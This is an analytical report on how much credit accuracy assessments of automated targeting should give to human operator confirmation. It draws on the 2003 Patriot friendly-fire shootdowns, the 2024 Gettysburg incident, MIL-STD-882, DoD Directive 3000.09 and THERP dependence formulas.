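The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings on one of the shootdowns. Two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from a mission over central Iraq when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile. The battery told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was under attack. Each unit's report made the others more confident that they were seeing a missile. Patriot missiles then destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot,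 Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley's 2017 account differs on two points. He says there was no ballistic missile, only a false track later attributed to electromagnetic interference. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. An Army report on the war, described in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, also says interference between the many electronic devices on the battlefield could have contributed.

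The accounts also differ on the order to fire. Central Command concluded that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there said, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. On this account, the order changed the system from one that could not fire without human action to one that would fire unless people stopped it, and they had almost no time to do so.

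The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a missile symbol is 100 times as likely to appear when a missile is coming as when none is. If two batteries make their errors independently, symbols on both are 10,000 times as likely when a missile is coming as when none is. But if the same interference produces both symbols, the figure stays at 100.

Another crew's experience shows how taking more time could prevent such an error. About 100 miles farther south, the second F/A-18's symbol also changed to a missile symbol on a battery's display. Riggs's sources said that this battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited to look more closely at the flight data and did not fire. The battery that shot down White's aircraft launched before anyone had checked the data page.

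The next day, the display at the battery that had fired showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery had lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, so this was the right decision, although the same distrust could have led them to ignore a real missile.

These details come from unnamed Army sources. None of the battalion's data recorders worked, so investigators could not check the details by replaying the engagement, and a replay audit like the one described earlier would have been impossible.

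### Two wrong targets in eleven

Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the targets were wrong. CBS News counts 12 engagements, including three with friendly aircraft, which would raise the error rate to 25%. However, the third aircraft was the F-16, and Patriot never fired at it.

The 18% is a very rough estimate because there were so few engagements. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, and even that assumes the engagements were independent, which is doubtful because they involved the same software and took place in the same war. The figure describes what happened in Iraq well enough, but it can't be used to predict the error rate in another conflict.

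The error rate depends on the denominator as much here as in the running example. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. Two losses in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, a tiny risk per flight. But crews had only nine ballistic missiles to shoot at, so there were about 4,600 friendly flights for each enemy missile, which the Board rounded to 4,000. With nine real missiles, Patriot could have kept the share of wrong targets below 1% only by shooting down no more than about one friendly aircraft in 450,000 flights.

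No exercise is large enough to demonstrate such a low rate directly. Even with no losses, assessors would need about 1.35 million independent flights to establish it with 95% confidence.

The 18% is not the crews' miss rate either, because calculating that requires knowing how many wrong nominations the crews saw and rejected. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) reports that false missile tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. If there were 200, about 96% of the missile nominations were false, and 1% of the false ones led to the loss of an aircraft.

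That does not imply a catch rate of 99%. CBS News reports that the computers usually corrected such mistakes themselves, so crews may have judged only a small share of the false tracks. Many tracks also showed objects that did not exist. The published counts do not show whether crews were good or poor at stopping the errors that remained.

### What tests and exercises had shown

Patriot had made similar mistakes before 2003. A 1996 Pentagon report, quoted by CBS News, found "very high 'fratricide' levels" (killing one's own side) in tests from the early 1990s. Patriot also engaged friendly aircraft in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, it would have shot down a formation of four F-16s if its missiles had been real. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the US Joint Forces Command confirmed the 2000 and 2002 incidents.

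Identification equipment also had a poor record. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises in the region. Transponders, the devices that answer IFF queries, had sometimes jammed because they received too many queries at once.

Warnings continued until the invasion. A battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks, but the Army did not tell the units in Kuwait. There, Riggs watched soldiers stare at the symbol of an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) also list false targets among the things crews had not trained for in simulators.

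According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army knew that the software misclassified some tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, but no test had checked whether they could. This was the most important gap in the testing, and it meant that the Army relied on a catch rate it had not measured.

The exercises did reveal the type of error, but they did not reproduce the conditions that made it hard to stop.

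| | What the Army had prepared for | What crews faced in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Heavy missile attacks | Nine ballistic missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, and no Iraqi aircraft |
| Crew skills | Routine drills with predictable steps | False and ambiguous tracks |
| Communications | Air-defence systems that share what they see | Isolated batteries, some with weak links to their own headquarters |
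| Identification | Aircraft that answer IFF queries | Failed equipment and missing codes |
| Trust in the software | Crews who accept its classifications without question | Hundreds of false missile tracks |

The crews' inexperience was a particular weakness. According to Hawley, the Army used less experienced crews after 1991 and gave them less training. Training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and the Army briefing said crews had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

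*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites an estimate that people need at least 5,000 hours of practice to reach the first level of expertise in a complex activity. This is a general figure, not a measurement of Patriot crews. The report also stresses that practice must include expert feedback, and that soldiers learn little from playing through simulated battles without it.

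### Crew error or equipment failure

The inquiries agreed on most of the facts but emphasised different causes. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the software's criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, the battery's isolation and the aircraft's faulty IFF. The minister said in summary that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

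The US Army's board of inquiry was harder on training. Its report is classified, but Hawley and colleagues quote its criticism that the Army taught "rote drills" instead of judgment. The board considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The Defense Science Board first faulted the equipment, finding that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly". It was puzzled that the military had never fixed a problem seen in many exercises. It also criticised the lack of shared information between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation that suited heavy missile attacks but not conditions over Iraq.

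General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's team to study the human role in the shootdowns. He was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and their "absolute trust in automation". The team agreed that crews had relied too much on the system, but traced this to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Army had automated functions without working out what people would still have to do, or whether they could do it.

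Equipment failure is the stronger explanation for the Tornado shootdown. The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch, regardless of how well the crew performed. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft too, but the crew's training and rules discouraged it.

Failed IFF explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. If interference created the false track, a reply from White's aircraft might not have removed it. The crew farther south used the same type of system and held their fire after looking at the flight data, which suggests that crews could catch this kind of error when they had time. The battery that fired believed it had only seconds before a missile hit.

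The two sides also disagree about individual blame. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command's investigation found violations of standard launch procedures. Hawley writes that the Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers readied, because the officer could have stopped the attack after the launch. He calls this hindsight and believes the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

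Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he was not neutral. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system. In a thesis on the Tornado, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) likewise argues that investigators should ask why people's decisions made sense to them at the time, rather than stop when they find an operator to blame.

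### A success at missile defence

Despite the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth was probable. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Earlier claims about Patriot give some reason for caution. After the 1991 war, the Army reduced its count of destroyed Iraqi warheads from 45 to 24, and outside analysts thought the true number was far lower, according to the Los Angeles Times. The evidence from 2003 is better because other sensors observed most of the interceptions, but nine successes in nine attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 66%.

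Both judgements can be right because they concern different errors. Readiness to fire helped the crews stop real missiles, but it also made them more likely to fire at friendly aircraft. An assessment that counted only intercepted missiles would have given Patriot a perfect score and missed the shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

Requiring more evidence before each launch would also have been risky. According to the Army's report on the war, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one type of short-range Iraqi rocket. If they had waited for headquarters to confirm every track, they might have let some rockets through.

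### Reforms and the 2006 test

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the rule was never tested in the hardest case. Hawley notes that permission would often have taken too long, and that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

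The British recommendations focused on identification. They included checking every aircraft's IFF by radio query after take-off and modifying the Tornado to show a cockpit warning whenever its IFF failed. In 2004 the ministry said it was carrying out the recommendations.

The US Army wrote new software, added incidents like those in Iraq to its training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. It also tried moving firing decisions from the two soldiers in the control station to a larger team at the battalion command post, similar to the team on a Navy cruiser. This was meant to give the people making the decisions a better view of the whole airspace.

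A 2006 test of these changes was discouraging. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that crews completed their training events but did not reach the performance goals. Hawley writes in his 2007 report that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test itself. Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not adequately prepare operators for the demands of the new software.

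The poor training also made the test hard to interpret. If a crew shot down a friendly aircraft, assessors could not tell whether the new design had failed or the crew had never learned to use it. Organisers rewrote some test events to avoid tasks the crews could not do, which made the test easier to finish but less useful for predicting performance in combat.

Army procedures made such problems easy to postpone. The people responsible for equipment had to submit a plan for correcting any fault a test revealed, and evaluators tracked their progress, but this requirement didn't apply to training faults. Testers also classed soldiers' performance as a support matter rather than part of the system's performance. According to Hawley, the request to release the new software mostly left out the human problems.

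Ten years later, Hawley found only partial improvement. The Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added more oversight of firing decisions. But it had not made training substantially longer, and soldiers still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if a person sits at the controls.

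### The Gettysburg shootdown

On December 22, 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the ship's crew had mistaken the aircraft for incoming anti-ship missiles. It described problems with identification equipment, training and coordination between the ships.

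As in 2003, a crew that expected missiles had to recognise returning friendly aircraft, and the equipment that should have identified them did not work properly. However, the *Gettysburg* belonged to the same naval group as the carrier that had launched the jets, while the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had to reach its own headquarters through another unit's radio. The cruiser also used a different combat system, Aegis, which the *Vincennes* carried when it shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988.

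## Crediting operator confirmation in accuracy assessments

An accuracy assessment can start from the classifier's false-alarm rate and lower it because a person approves each target. The factor by which the assessment lowers the rate is the risk-reduction credit:

credit = wrong nominations ÷ wrong approvals = 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate)

Operators in the running example approve 9 of 45 wrong nominations, so their credit is 5. A catch rate of 50% gives a credit of 2, 90% gives 10 and 95% gives 20. Claims of very high catch rates therefore need a lot of evidence. Moving from 90% to 95% doubles the credit, but showing that a group at 95% is better than 90% takes roughly 200 independent judgments of wrong nominations.

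The factor of 5 is the right one for estimating how often this weapon attacks civilian objects. The factor of 2 from the earlier comparison with a stricter classifier is more useful for deciding whether the operators improve on software alone.

Whether approval lowers the error rate fivefold depends on how this weapon's operators handle this classifier's mistakes in service. Neither a rule requiring approval nor a high score on a vehicle-recognition test is evidence that it does.

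### Control categories in MIL-STD-882

US weapons programmes manage accident risk under *MIL-STD-882E*, a system-safety standard that the Defense Department issued in May 2012. The latest edition in the document history on GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* page, dated September 27, 2023, amended version E. In 2024 a working group identified 62 gaps in the standard and discussed how to prepare a version F.

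The standard does not assign software a failure rate because engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software the way they estimate that of hardware, according to a passage quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools. Engineers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has. This gives an index from 1 to 5 that sets the minimum safety work. The table shows the index for accidents that could kill someone.

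| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information that calls for immediate operator action | 1 | The same |
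| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to prevent an accident | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | None |

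A weapon that attacks unless an operator vetoes the target belongs in category 2 at best. If an operator must approve each target, developers could argue for category 3 and skip the code analysis. But category 3 requires independent safeguards, and an operator who looks at the same image as the classifier may not count as one. Category 4 does not fit, because an operator has to reject a wrong nomination to prevent an accident.

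Human approval can thus reduce how much work the standard requires on the software. It does not justify dividing the classifier's error rate by some number, and an assessor who treats a lower category as a lower error rate has misread the standard.

Under the Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook, which supports the standard, engineers who need a number for the probability of a software error set it to 1 unless analysis justifies a lower figure. Assessors could likewise assume that operators have a miss rate of 100% until somebody has measured it.

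### Operator-selected targets in Directive 3000.09

US policy on autonomy in weapons credits human target selection differently, by using it to classify the weapon. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The software may still find, identify and prioritise possible targets and present them to the operator. A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself is autonomous, even if an operator can override it. The running example's weapon is therefore semi-autonomous when operators approve each target and autonomous when they can only veto. MIL-STD-882 uses the term differently and can classify the same veto arrangement as "semi-autonomous".

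Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous operation are exempt, as are some defensive systems that people supervise.

The exemption depends on who selects the target, and the directive sets no minimum for how many wrong nominations the operator must catch. A weapon qualifies whether its operators approve all 45 wrong nominations or only 9. The exemption covers only the senior review, so semi-autonomous weapons still need realistic testing, a legal review, an understandable interface and certified operator training. Their developers must also test later software changes to make sure critical safety features have not deteriorated.

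The directive's definitions leave some doubt about whether a wrong approval counts as an unintended engagement. The directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, but it defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". An operator who approves an attack on a tractor, believing it is a tank, did intend to attack that object. An assessment that excludes such cases would miss the main error that confirmation is supposed to prevent.

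One approval can also cover several objects. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, the operator has not judged each object they find, so a catch rate measured on single nominations would not apply.

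The same article describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If only policy gives a weapon's operators this role, a policy change could remove the credit for their confirmation without any change to the software.

The 2023 directive was still in force in July 2026, but the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, so assessors need to check for a newer version. The 2023 version does not require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version did not require one either.

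### Operator credit in process plants

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries estimate how reliably human operators prevent accidents. In a method called layer of protection analysis, they list the safeguards between a fault and an accident and estimate how often each would fail when needed. Suppose a valve sticks and pressure rises in a tank once every ten years. If an alarm sounds and an operator shuts off the flow nine times out of ten, the estimated frequency of a dangerous overpressure falls to once in a hundred years.

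Engineers usually cap the credit for an operator's response to an alarm at 10. The cap partly reflects the international standard IEC 61511, which limits the credit for a plant's ordinary control system, through which most alarms reach operators. To claim even this much, engineers have to show several things:

- The fault that causes the danger does not also disable the alarm.
- The operator has enough time to notice the alarm, work out what to do and do it. Guides commonly ask for at least ten minutes, and often more.
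- The response is simple, written down and part of the operator's training.
- The plant tests the alarm and the response regularly.

Target confirmation meets these conditions poorly. The classifier that makes the mistake also produces the message the operator sees, and the operator may have 72 seconds or less. A more basic difference is that a plant operator gets an alarm when something is wrong, whereas a wrong nomination looks like a target, so no signal prompts the operator to reject it.

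A cap of 10 would therefore be generous for a targeting cell. It corresponds to a catch rate of 90%, while the experiments described earlier suggest that attentive people catch 50–70% of errors, which corresponds to a credit of about 2 to 3. The process industry's conditions are more useful than its cap, because assessors can use them as a checklist before accepting any credit.

### Dependence formulas from THERP

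Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when one person checked another's work. In a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann suggested that a person checking someone else's routine work misses about one error in ten with a written procedure and one in five without. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), then adjusts such figures for dependence, the tendency of a second task to fail because the first one did.

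Let N be the basic failure probability, which applies if the tasks are independent. The handbook gives a formula for each of five levels of dependence. The table applies these formulas to an operator who supposedly catches 95% of errors, so N is 0.05.

| Dependence | Probability of failure after an earlier failure | With N = 0.05 | Credit | Wrong approvals out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | 20 | 2 |
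| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.10 | 10 | 4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.19 | 5.4 | 8 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 24 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45 |

Even low dependence halves the credit. Under the formulas, even if N falls to zero, an operator still fails one time in 20 with low dependence, one time in seven with moderate dependence, and half the time with high dependence. Better recognition training therefore cannot raise the credit above 7 under moderate dependence or above 2 under high dependence. A separate source of evidence could increase the credit more than training because it lowers the dependence.

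The operators in the running example mistake 20% of civilian objects for targets when they work alone. High dependence gives them a miss rate of 60%, close to the 58% calculated earlier with a correlation of 0.5 between the classifier's and operator's evidence.

Swain and Guttmann set these levels largely by expert judgment, and they had in mind people who work together rather than a person checking a classifier. The formulas are useful for testing how much an assumed credit depends on independence, but they cannot establish which level applies to a particular weapon. A military that wants to claim credit therefore still has to run a trial.

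### Building a defensible credit

The following method uses the running example with an invented trial.

Assessors can measure the miss rate on the classifier's real errors. Thirty-six of the weapon's operators each judge 20 of the classifier's actual mistakes, mixed with correct nominations, on their normal display. They approve the mistake in 144 of these 720 judgments, so the miss rate is 20% and the credit would be 5. The measured rate already includes any dependence between classifier and operator, so assessors don't have to choose a THERP dependence level.

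**The credit should be based on the upper confidence limit.** The 95% interval for the miss rate, allowing for differences between operators, runs from 15% to 25%. At 25%, the credit is 4 and the estimate rises from 9 wrong approvals to 11. A small trial produces a wider interval and therefore less credit, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger one.

**The credit should cover only tested conditions.** Suppose every image in the trial had at least one pixel per 0.2 m, operators had 72 seconds for each nomination, and no shift lasted more than eight hours. In service, 36 of 45 wrong nominations (80%) fall within all three limits, and operators approve up to 9 of them. The other 9 wrong nominations involve coarser images, less decision time or longer shifts. These conditions are untested, so the assessor assumes that operators approve all 9. That brings the total approved to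 18, and the credit drops to 45/18, or 2.5.

The military could avoid this loss by testing the missing conditions or by forbidding attacks in them. A ban would cut the estimated number of wrong approvals to 9. But if 20% of the correct nominations also occur in those conditions, operators would approve only about 65 military objects instead of 81.

After each software change, assessors should recheck what share of wrong nominations operators catch. An update that cuts wrong nominations from 45 to 22 may leave the most convincing ones, and operators may become less careful as errors grow rarer. But if the assessor gives no credit for operators' catches until a new trial, the estimate rises from 18 wrong approvals to 22, even though the classifier has improved. That could discourage useful updates.

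A compromise is to run the new classifier on the old recordings. Suppose it makes 22 mistakes, 18 of which the old version also made, and operators approve at most 40% of those 18 under the same rules. If the assessor assumes that operators would approve all four new mistakes, the provisional estimate is about 11 approved mistakes. The assessor should replace this estimate with a measured figure as soon as operators have judged the new version's nominations.

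Updates that change the interface need a retest even if the classifier stays the same. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla changed the controls and alerts of its driver-assistance software in a December 2023 recall of two million cars. Drivers received no training and could skip the written summary. In April 2024 the US road safety agency opened an investigation that covered the update.

The table compares the results with a credit that assumes operators catch 95% of wrong nominations. All rows assume that operators approve 81 military objects.

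| Basis for the credit | Miss rate | Credit | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed catch rate of 95% | 5% | 20 | 2 | 3% |
| Trial result | 20% | 5 | 9 | 10% |
| Upper limit of the trial | 25% | 4 | 11 | 12% |
| Upper limit, with no credit outside tested conditions | 40% | 2.5 | 18 | 18% |
| No credit | 100% | 1 | 45 | 36% |

The cautious estimate is eight times the assumed one for the same weapon and the same people. It is probably too high, because operators are likely to catch some errors in untested conditions too. A commander deciding whether to use the weapon should see both the 9 from the trial and the 18, along with the conditions that account for the difference.

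### What the credit costs

Raising the approval threshold can increase the credit, but it can also lead operators to reject more correct nominations. If operators in the running example raised their threshold enough to earn a credit of more than 30, they would reject 38% of correct nominations instead of 10%. An assessment should therefore report the wrongful rejection rate alongside the credit.

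Approval also takes time. At 72 seconds each, 135 nominations take one person 2.7 hours, or a cell of 20 people about eight minutes. In 72 seconds, a truck going 10 miles an hour moves about 320 m and may drive out of range or into a crowded street. Operators can also use the extra time to learn something that prevents a mistake, as the crew of a Patriot battery did when it held its fire in 2003.

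The most serious harm may come from how developers respond to the credit. Suppose a weapon must attack no more than 1% of the civilian objects it encounters, which is 9 in the running example. With an assumed credit of 20, the classifier could nominate 180 civilian objects and still meet that requirement. Developers could then lower its threshold until it found 98 of the 100 military objects instead of 90, which would look like an improvement.

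If the operators still caught 80% of the wrong nominations, they would approve 36 civilian objects, four times the limit. They would also have 278 nominations to judge instead of 135, which could lower their catch rate further. An unproven credit for human approval can therefore make a weapon more dangerous than if developers had ignored the operators.

With the measured credit of 2.5, the classifier could nominate at most 22 civilian objects. Developers would have to make it stricter, and it would then find about 83 military objects. They would then need to repeat the trial, because changing the classifier's threshold changes which mistakes it makes.

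### Positions on how much credit to give

Supporters of full credit argue that a wrong nomination harms nobody until an operator approves it. The operator makes the decision, often with maps, intercepted messages and knowledge of the mission that the classifier lacks. They add that commanders have always acted on imperfect reports without first calculating how many of a scout's errors an officer would catch. They see the classifier as one more source, and believe its mistakes should not count against the weapon.

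This is a reasonable account of who decides, but it isn't evidence of how often the decision is right. Before 2003 the US Army also assumed that Patriot crews would compensate for known software errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. If operators do have better information than participants in laboratory experiments, a trial should show it.

At the other extreme, an assessor could give no credit for operator confirmation. Human checks may fail when a military most needs them, in a rush of nominations or at the end of a long night. Oliverio reports that critics at the September 2026 congressional hearing worried that AI leaves less time to intervene. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error. Giving no credit would force developers to make the classifier acceptable by itself. The pass/fail test in the Just Security commentary on protected emblems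 applies this approach to one kind of error, although the commentary also calls human judgment indispensable.

Giving operator confirmation no credit hides the difference between a cell that stops 36 of 45 wrong nominations and one that stops none. Better displays, shorter shifts or more training then do nothing to improve the assessed accuracy. It could also encourage a military to remove the operators. If confirmation loses 9 correct targets and adds several minutes but earns no credit in the assessment, a programme manager may ask why the weapon needs it.

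Crediting operator confirmation only when its effect has been measured avoids both problems and is the most defensible rule for estimating error rates. In practice, however, a trial takes hundreds of hours of operators' time, its result no longer applies once the software changes, and no trial fully reproduces combat. A precise-looking number could also give commanders too much confidence. These are reasons to report a cautious limit and the conditions under which it holds, and to give no credit where a trial is impossible. They do not justify using an assumed figure, which is subject to the same uncertainties.

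Better records would make measurement easier. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require records of how weapons select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If near misses included wrong nominations that operators rejected, assessors could compare them with the wrong nominations that operators approved. The draft gives the Pentagon's operational test office a larger role, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

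Some people would require a person's approval even if it did not reduce errors, and even if the machine had a lower error rate than any human team. The Senate draft calls for "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which is a different aim from accuracy. A person can refuse an attack because the enemy seems to be surrendering, or because the likely harm to civilians is too great for the military gain. On this view, someone also has to answer for the decision to kill.

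This argument does not depend on a risk-reduction credit and cannot justify one. A military can require approval for moral or legal reasons and still record a credit of 1 if operators catch no errors. Measurement also matters for accountability, because it is unfair to blame an operator for a mistake that the display gave no way to recognise. Kahn and colleagues quote the transport researcher David Zipper's similar point that blaming road users for crashes implies that nobody else could have prevented them. If a trial shows that trained operators approve most wrong nominations of a certain kind, the people who fielded the weapon knew about the danger and share responsibility for the next such error.
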